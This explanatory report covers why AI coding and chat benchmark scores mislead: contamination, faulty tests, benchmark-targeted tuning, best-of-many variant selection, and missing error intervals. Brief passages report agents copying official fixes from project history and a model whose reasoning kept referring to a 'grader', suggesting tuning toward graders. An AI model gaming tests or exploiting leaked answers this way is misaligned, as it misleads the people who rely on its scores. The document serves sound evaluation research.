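### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had checked its 500 tasks. Most leading developers came to report scores on it, but OpenAI stopped in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

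Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the task description. An agent that solves the problem correctly but gives the function another name will fail.

OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The tasks come from public software projects, so the models' training data could have included the fixes from the projects' own code as well as from copies of the benchmark.

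The two faults make each other worse. The audit's 59.4% is 82 tasks, so a model that could pass none of them would score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Much of any further gain must therefore come from meeting requirements that the descriptions leave out, which is easier for a model that has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that Django 4.1 had introduced a parameter, which the tests required but the description didn't ask for.

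By September 2026, Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, carried the label "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% do, even if the 362 tasks it didn't examine are all sound.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing this benchmark too, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision released in October, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and stopped agents from looking up solutions during the test. It acknowledges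 that this can't undo memorization during training.

### Training for the format

A developer can raise a score without training on any of the test questions. It can write thousands of similar questions, train the model to use the expected answer format, or reward whatever seems to score well with the grader. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing".

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on conversations from Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Increasing the share of these conversations in the fine-tuning data from none to 70% raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena-Hard is a separate test built from similar prompts, so the model had learned something that carried over to new questions of the same kind. Whether this is overfitting depends on what the score is meant to measure.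 The improvement is real if the aim is to measure how well the model handles Arena users' requests, but someone who takes the score as a measure of general usefulness will be misled.

One way to find such effects is to alter the tasks slightly. The benchmark MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase file names, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking* repeated this experiment and reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. DeepSWE was supposed to resist contamination. According to Epoch AI, its developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. Some of these drops may have another cause, since a changed requirement can make a task harder even for an agent that has never seen the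 original.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to rule this out by disguising the software in SWE-bench Verified without changing what it does. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The four models they tested scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised tasks. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the problems had almost none. On 110 tasks written after its release, GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% with or without the disguise.

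Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise doesn't make the tasks harder, but 110 difficult tasks are a weak check. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have been about five successes, which chance could easily hide.

The drop also doesn't have to come from memorized answers. A human programmer who knows Django well would be slower if someone renamed everything in it, and that knowledge is useful to anyone whose software runs on Django. The original score may be the better guide for those users, while the disguised score is probably better for a company with private code that no model has seen.

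### Choosing the prompt and the scaffold

Adjusting the prompt and the scaffold can make a score more accurate. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. The earlier scores had underestimated what the models could do with good tools. Evaluators call this kind of tuning "elicitation". Testing the most a model can do requires it, because a poor prompt systematically lowers scores.

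The result is fair only if users can get the same set-up and rival models have had a similar amount of tuning. The tester should also choose the set-up on one group of questions and measure the score on another. Otherwise the chosen prompt may score highest partly by luck on those questions.

A scaffold can also raise the score by giving the agent access to the answers. An agent may find the official fix on the web or in the project's stored history of later changes, whereas a programmer fixing a new bug has no such fix to copy. NIST calls this "solution contamination". Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested coding agents in its standard environment and in a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell from 91.2% to 82.0%, and Opus 4.7 from 84.8% to 80.5%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth to last among the 18 configurations.

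### The best of several variants

A developer can get a higher score without any tuning by testing several variants and publishing the best result. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and their scores follow a bell curve around the same mean with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the same as model A's between runs. Each variant has about a 7% chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but there is a 50% chance that at least one of the ten will. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.7 points too high.

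| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2.5 |

Running the winning variant again would remove this excess, because its expected score is still the common mean. Averaging many runs of each variant before choosing would prevent most of the excess, but the winner could still benefit from the particular questions in the benchmark. If the variants' strengths vary across questions as much as models A and B's did, the best of ten would still score about 0.7 points higher on these 500 questions than on new ones.

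The variants usually do differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score brings some real gain as well as luck. If ten prompts are each tested once, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the figure in model A's uncertainty budget, then their scores have a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 1.1²), or 1.25 points. The best score is expected to be 1.9 points above the mean. Only 0.36/1.57 of that lead, about 0.4 points, comes from the prompt being better, and the other 1.5 points are luck.

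### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns people's votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many private variants there, and that only the released model's score became public. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Over the same period they counted ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

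The researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to see what a developer could gain. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

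LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any developer may test private variants and that the policy had been public since March 2024. It also points out that the identical copies' ratings, which differed by 17 points, were within each other's margins of error. Each rating had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Arena malfunctioned, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings gains from the noise.

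The size of the gain was also in dispute. Singh and colleagues say in their summary that testing ten variants could add about 100 points, but in describing the same simulation they give about 50 points for twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and expects the excess to disappear as people vote on the released model.

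Messing later reached a similar figure, estimating that with 3,464 votes per model, the best of 27 variants would gain about 10 points from luck. Both estimates imply that a single rating has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The smaller figures are therefore more believable than 50 or 100, though 10 points can still move a model past close rivals. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

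LMArena also argues that the purpose of a good benchmark is to find the best variant. That is reasonable if people can then use the winning model. In April 2025, though, the Arena's organisers said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference, and that they were adding the publicly available version separately. Voters did prefer the customized version, so new votes would not have corrected its rating, but that rating was not evidence about the model that others could download. Willison also objects that hiding the other variants' scores conceals how well the companies are doing at building useful models.

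When model judges replace human voters, a developer can exploit more luck by also looking for a favourable judge or prompt. In Messing's sample of Arena comparisons, the best of 27 variants gained 56 points with one judge and one wording of its instructions. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced the gain to 32 points. With 3,464 comparisons per model, the projected gains are 41 points without averaging and 7 with it. Averaging reduces gains from this kind of luck, but a model trained to please all three judges would keep its advantage.

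### Do the rankings survive?

Correcting Terminal-Bench 2.0's faulty tasks changed the scores a lot but the order very little. The experiments on tuning give a more mixed answer:

| Change to the test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered requirements or code (MaxxBench) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Disguised software (Chen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
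| | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| | GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Stricter environment (Cursor) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| No credit for recited questions (*Benchleaking*) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2% | 68.6% |
| | MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| | Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0% | 76.5% |

Among the models listed from the first three experiments, only GPT-5.4-mini and GPT 5.1 changed places, and their original scores were close. The order changed more in Cursor's full list of 18 configurations. Composer 2.5 fell to last place, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort rose from 15th to 8th, although only about 3 points separated those places in the standard environment. Some gaps changed even when the order didn't. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6, so the two tests would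 have given a buyer very different impressions of whether the newer model was worth a higher price. The order of the base models changed completely because one had memorized far more of the tests than the others, although the harsh scoring rule exaggerates the effect.

A large lead is therefore fairly good evidence of greater capability if the models had similar exposure to the benchmark and similar tuning, but outsiders rarely know whether they did.

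### Detecting a score that is too high

The spread of scores across repeated runs of the contaminated model in the first example will not reveal that 100 questions were in the training data, no matter how many runs there are. To find that out, the tester has to change the questions or the method of measurement.

Testing the model on new questions is the most direct check, but it requires many questions. If the model scores 76% on the 500 old questions and would average 70% on new ones, the standard error of the difference with 500 new questions is 2.8 points. One run on each set would give a statistically significant difference only about 57% of the time, or about 79% of the time with 2,000 new questions. The new questions may also happen to be harder, so the tester should give them to several models. If one model's score falls much more than the others', difficulty alone is a poor explanation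 for the drop.

Some checks look for memorization in models' answers. *SWE Atlas* compared agents' successful solutions with the official ones and found little similarity. This is evidence against word-for-word copying but doesn't rule out subtler help from memory. It also mentions that Anthropic checks its SWE-bench results for signs of memorization and excludes the affected problems from its main reported scores. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one of the answer options in multiple-choice questions and asked three models to fill it in. They succeeded less often on newly generated questions than on those from established benchmarks, as one would expect if they had memorized some of the older questions.

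A second measure of the same skill can reveal faults that the first measure shares with the model's training data. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of software projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review solutions that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. A test of a different skill is harder to interpret. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 had coding scores close to those of the leading models, but did only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's biology tests. This gap could come from tuning to coding benchmarks, or the model may simply be better at coding than at biology. More suspiciously, the model's written reasoning often mentioned a "grader", even on tasks that had none.

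Keeping the questions secret prevents much of the problem. In July 2026, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, in which developers submit models for testing on data they can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme begins with models that process both images and text, and covers quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Researchers can contribute their own data and see how leading models compare on it. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warns that results from the first few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere.

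Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes its other faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. Developers who receive only a score from a hidden test must trust its operator to check the answer key. A developer who can submit many variants can still pick one that scored well by luck, so the operator has to limit submissions or publish every result. The questions also stay secret only if the operator controls where they go, since testing a model through its developer's own servers sends the questions to the developer.

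## Reporting a score, and reading one that has no interval

An outsider can calculate an interval only from what the tester publishes, which is often little more than a percentage and the name of a benchmark. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers on agents report a score from a single run of each task.

### What developers and leaderboards publish

Developers' charts showed error bars more often in 2026, but readers usually had to guess what the bars meant. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) collects examples. Google DeepMind gave standard errors for a mathematics system. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards, printed a "±" that it explains on its full leaderboard only as a "range". Anthropic's note read "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could describe either standard errors or intervals. Arawjo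 found clearly labelled 95% intervals on only one chart, from METR. Arawjo also cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test.

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and named two, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, that publish intervals that account for the choice of questions. None of the ten measures how much of the variation in its scores comes from the prompt or the temperature. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistical methods, concludes that the methods already exist but testers have adopted them unevenly.

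Some leaderboards publish much more about their procedure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the number of questions, the number of runs and the grading method for all nine evaluations in the firm's index. The last column below shows the largest 95% margin, calculated from the number of questions and given in points either way, that the choice of questions and random variation between runs could together produce if the questions are independent.

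| Evaluation | Questions or tasks | Runs | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 3,000 | 1 | 1.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (reasoning and knowledge) | 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 657 | 1 | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 132 | 3 | 8.5 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5 | 9.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 12.1 |
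| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 5 | 15.5 |

The ninth evaluation has 91 tasks in only four scenarios and rates models by comparing their work in pairs, so this formula doesn't fit it. Artificial Analysis repeats the small benchmarks and runs the large ones once. Repetition reduces run-to-run variation where it is greatest, but running a 66-task benchmark three times doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 66 tasks. The 70-task science benchmark and the 3,000-question one each have a 15% weight in the index, so the smaller one contributes several times as much uncertainty.

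Terminal-Bench's leaderboard gives each agent's scaffold, effort setting, token use and cost, as well as a margin. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 64.8% ± 3.1. According to a note, the margin reflects run-to-run variation, so it doesn't account for variation from the choice of tasks. The same page summarizes 17 other benchmarks without margins, including OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use on which Claude Opus 5 scored 44.33%. With 108 tasks, the standard error of that score is nearly 5 points, so the two decimal places mean very little.

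### What a full report contains

A complete report can be short. The example below is for model A, which scored 70% on a 500-question benchmark, and it uses the uncertainty budget worked out earlier for five runs. The set-up details are invented.

| Item | Entry for model A | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Expected one-try accuracy on questions of this kind | The same data give a different interval for benchmark accuracy |
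| Size of the test | 500 ungrouped questions, five runs | Five runs don't make 2,500 questions |
| What varied | Answering seed, day and hour | The scatter between runs reflects only these |
| What stayed fixed | Model and benchmark versions, prompt, tools, token limit, answer key | The runs can't reveal the effects of these |
| Result | 70.0%, 95% interval 66.3% to 73.7% | |
| What the interval covers | Choice of questions, run-to-run variation, sensible rewordings of the prompt | Many published intervals cover only one of these |
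| How the tester chose the set-up | Best of four prompts on 100 other questions; no other variants tested | A choice made on the test questions would raise the score |
| Question-level results | A file of 2,500 marks | Others can make paired comparisons |

A benchmark's version can change a score a lot. Claude Opus 5 led Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 42.7% and scored 53.9% on version 4.0, which came out a month later. GPT-5.6 Sol was half a point ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the old version and 7 points behind on the new one. Version 4.0 dropped eight of the 74 tasks, revised about twenty and changed the agents' time and memory. Even if Opus 5 had failed all eight dropped tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to about 48%, so the other changes must have mattered too. The agents' settings may also have differed between the two leaderboards.

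A report on an agent also has to name the scaffold, because the choice of scaffold depends on the claim. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim a tester might want to support and recommends a scaffold for each. It notes that a scaffold that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task it never completes with a simpler scaffold. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should use the more elaborate scaffold, even if most customers use the simpler one.

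The amount of computing used belongs in the report for a similar reason. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's success rate by at most 8 points, but it changed the tokens used per solved task by up to a factor of 40. A buyer who saw only the success rates would miss most of the difference in cost.

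Testers usually adjust the prompt or the grader's instructions after seeing some early results. They should record every such change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, according to *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* also says that the grading should be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. It advises testers to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample of answers.

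Testers can publish the question-level results needed for a paired comparison without publishing the questions. The file can give each question an arbitrary number and show whether each model got it right, with a group number for any questions that share a source. Testers have a better excuse for leaving out these results than any other item, because published questions can leak into training data. Five of the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis's index are mostly or entirely private.

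### The NIST draft

NIST released a draft of its own guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. They are mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations, but NIST also invited comments from people who use the results, such as procurement specialists. In July, the International Network's document still cited the initial draft.

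Much of the draft's advice on reporting matches the table for model A. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes three practices. The first is statistical analysis, for which the draft draws on NIST's guide to uncertainty in physical measurements. The draft identifies two sources of variation that add together: the model's random choice of answers and the hypothetical sampling of questions. It also warns that an analysis may leave out the effects of the prompt format and the test environment. The second practice is to share the evaluation's details and data, and the third is to qualify claims.

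The draft makes a weaker recommendation about question-level results, that testers "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want transcripts to be required for any serious safety evaluation of agents. When they checked transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service test, the most common violation they found was a wrong charge or refund, which an overall accuracy score would not have shown.

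They also object that the draft treats repeated runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repetition to be a basic requirement, since a single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. They are right if the report makes a claim about consistency. For a claim about average accuracy, though, testers do have to weigh cost against uncertainty, and they may do better to spend the money on more questions.

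### Standard errors or 95% intervals

According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the NIST draft accepts either confidence intervals or standard errors. Arawjo agrees that testers should report standard errors but thinks they shouldn't draw them as error bars. A bar of one standard error each way has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, and Arawjo says people read it as nearly certain to contain it. If two such bars don't overlap, many readers will conclude that one model is better.

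If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the gap is √2 times that of either score, so *z* is 1.4, and two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time. If the bars are 95% intervals, *z* is 2.8 and the figure is 0.6%. Readers who check only whether the bars overlap can therefore accept weak evidence when the bars are one standard error, and miss real differences when they are 95% intervals. Bars of about 1.4 standard errors would just touch when the figure is 5%, but they would be too short to be 95% intervals for each score, and no length works for paired comparisons.

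Standard errors belong in a table, where readers can combine them with other sources of uncertainty. A chart of separate scores should show 95% intervals and label them. If the claim is that one model beats another, the chart should show the gap between their scores with its own interval. This also applies to safety claims. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations, which is a claim about a gap.

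Arawjo also suggests replacing bars that end sharply with bars that are solid across the 95% interval and fade through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. A 2014 study by Correll and Gleicher found that people draw more accurate conclusions from bars that fade, because a sharp end encourages them to treat values just inside and just outside it very differently.

Confusing a standard error with a 95% margin changes the width of an error bar by a factor of two. Leaving out a source of uncertainty can matter more, as Terminal-Bench's ± 3.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 shows. The leaderboard doesn't specify which kind of margin this is, but a reader can work it out. Each of its scores corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 330, which implies five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. At a score of 64.8%, run-to-run luck over 330 attempts can give a standard error of at most √(0.648 × 0.352/330), or 2.6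 points. All 23 margins on the leaderboard are larger than the maximum standard error for their scores, so they are probably 95% margins.

On that reading, the standard error from run-to-run luck is 3.1/1.96, or 1.58 points. This implies a run-to-run variance of 330 × 0.0158², or about 0.08, out of a total of 0.228. The remaining 0.146 lies between tasks, so the standard error for tasks of this kind is

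√(0.146/66 + 0.08/330) = 0.050, or 5.0 points.

The 95% margin is 9.7 points, about three times the published margin. Anthropic's phrase "within problems" suggests the same limitation, because resampling the attempts at each problem doesn't change which problems are in the set.

### Reading a lone score

Suppose a news story reports only that a new model scored 70% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A reader can still estimate most of the uncertainty.

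The most useful fact to look up is the number of tasks, which the benchmark's page lists as 66. For a score of 70%, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/66), or 5.6 points, and a 95% margin of 11 points either way. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small benchmarks, runs from 58% to 80%. Dividing 100 by the square root of the number of tasks gives a quick but slightly wide estimate of the margin, here 12 points.

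If the score came from one run, this margin already includes run-to-run luck, and adding that luck separately would count it twice. If the score is an average of several runs, the correct margin is somewhat narrower, as it was for Opus 5.5. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs can safely use the single-run margin. Tasks that share a source would make the margin wider still.

Next, the reader can allow for anything the tester held fixed that will be different in use. This requires a Type B evaluation, based on other people's experiments. If the reader judges that changing the scaffold typically moves a score by about 3 points, which fits the range that Vats and Golev found, the combined standard error is √(5.6² + 3²), or 6.4 points. The margin grows only from 11 points to 12.5, because the standard error from so few tasks is already large.

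How the developer chose which result to publish affects the estimate as well as the margin. If the new model's run-to-run variance is 0.08, like Opus 5.5's, its scores on 66 tasks have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between runs. If the developer ran the test five times and published the best score, it would be about 4 points too high on average, and the reader's best estimate would be 66%. When the developer doesn't say how many runs or variants it tried, the reader can't make this correction, but should suspect that the score is too high rather than too low.

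If the story adds that a rival scored 62%, the reader can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of the gap between two similar models is about the same as that of one score. With one run of each model, the gap would have to be about 11 points to count as good evidence, so 8 points is not enough. Anthropic notes that the top models on coding leaderboards are often a few points apart.

Published margins can sometimes show which model is better on the tasks tested. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points on the leaderboard. Run-to-run variation alone gives that gap a standard error of 2.1 points, so Opus 5.5 is very probably better at these 66 tasks with the settings used. For other tasks of this kind, the standard error could be as low as 2.1 points if the same tasks are hard for both models, or about 7.3 points if their successes are unrelated. The lead is therefore between 0.9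 and 3.1 standard errors, and only per-task results can narrow that range.

### When one run is enough

Agent tests can be expensive. Terminal-Bench lists a full evaluation at about $100 for GPT-6 Luna, $4,700 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,600 for Claude Sonnet 5. A tester comparing twenty models has good reason to ask what another run would add.

Some gaps are so large that another run would be a waste of money for anyone who only wants to know which model is better. For example, Sonnet 5 scored 12.4% against Opus 5.5's 64.8%. Even if each score came from one run and the comparison was unpaired, the gap would be more than seven standard errors.

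Zhou and colleagues found that repetition also does little to improve the estimate of one model's generalized accuracy. If Terminal-Bench doubled the number of attempts for Opus 5.5, the cost would double, but the standard error would fall only from 5.0 points to 4.8. The same 330 attempts on 330 different tasks would give a standard error of 2.6 points. Messing tested this choice on 200 MMLU questions. At every budget tested, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new questions first and then new prompt wordings. Once the questions ran out, adding wordings eventually halved the error that remained after asking each question once.

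But new agent tasks are expensive to write, and a tester who can't get more of them still needs repeated runs to compare similar models or measure consistency. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. A buyer therefore can't assume a model with a higher single-run score is also more reliable.

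A tester with one run of 66 tasks can calculate the 11-point margin from the score alone, so the expense of repeated runs doesn't justify leaving out the interval. Publishing the 66 marks also costs almost nothing.
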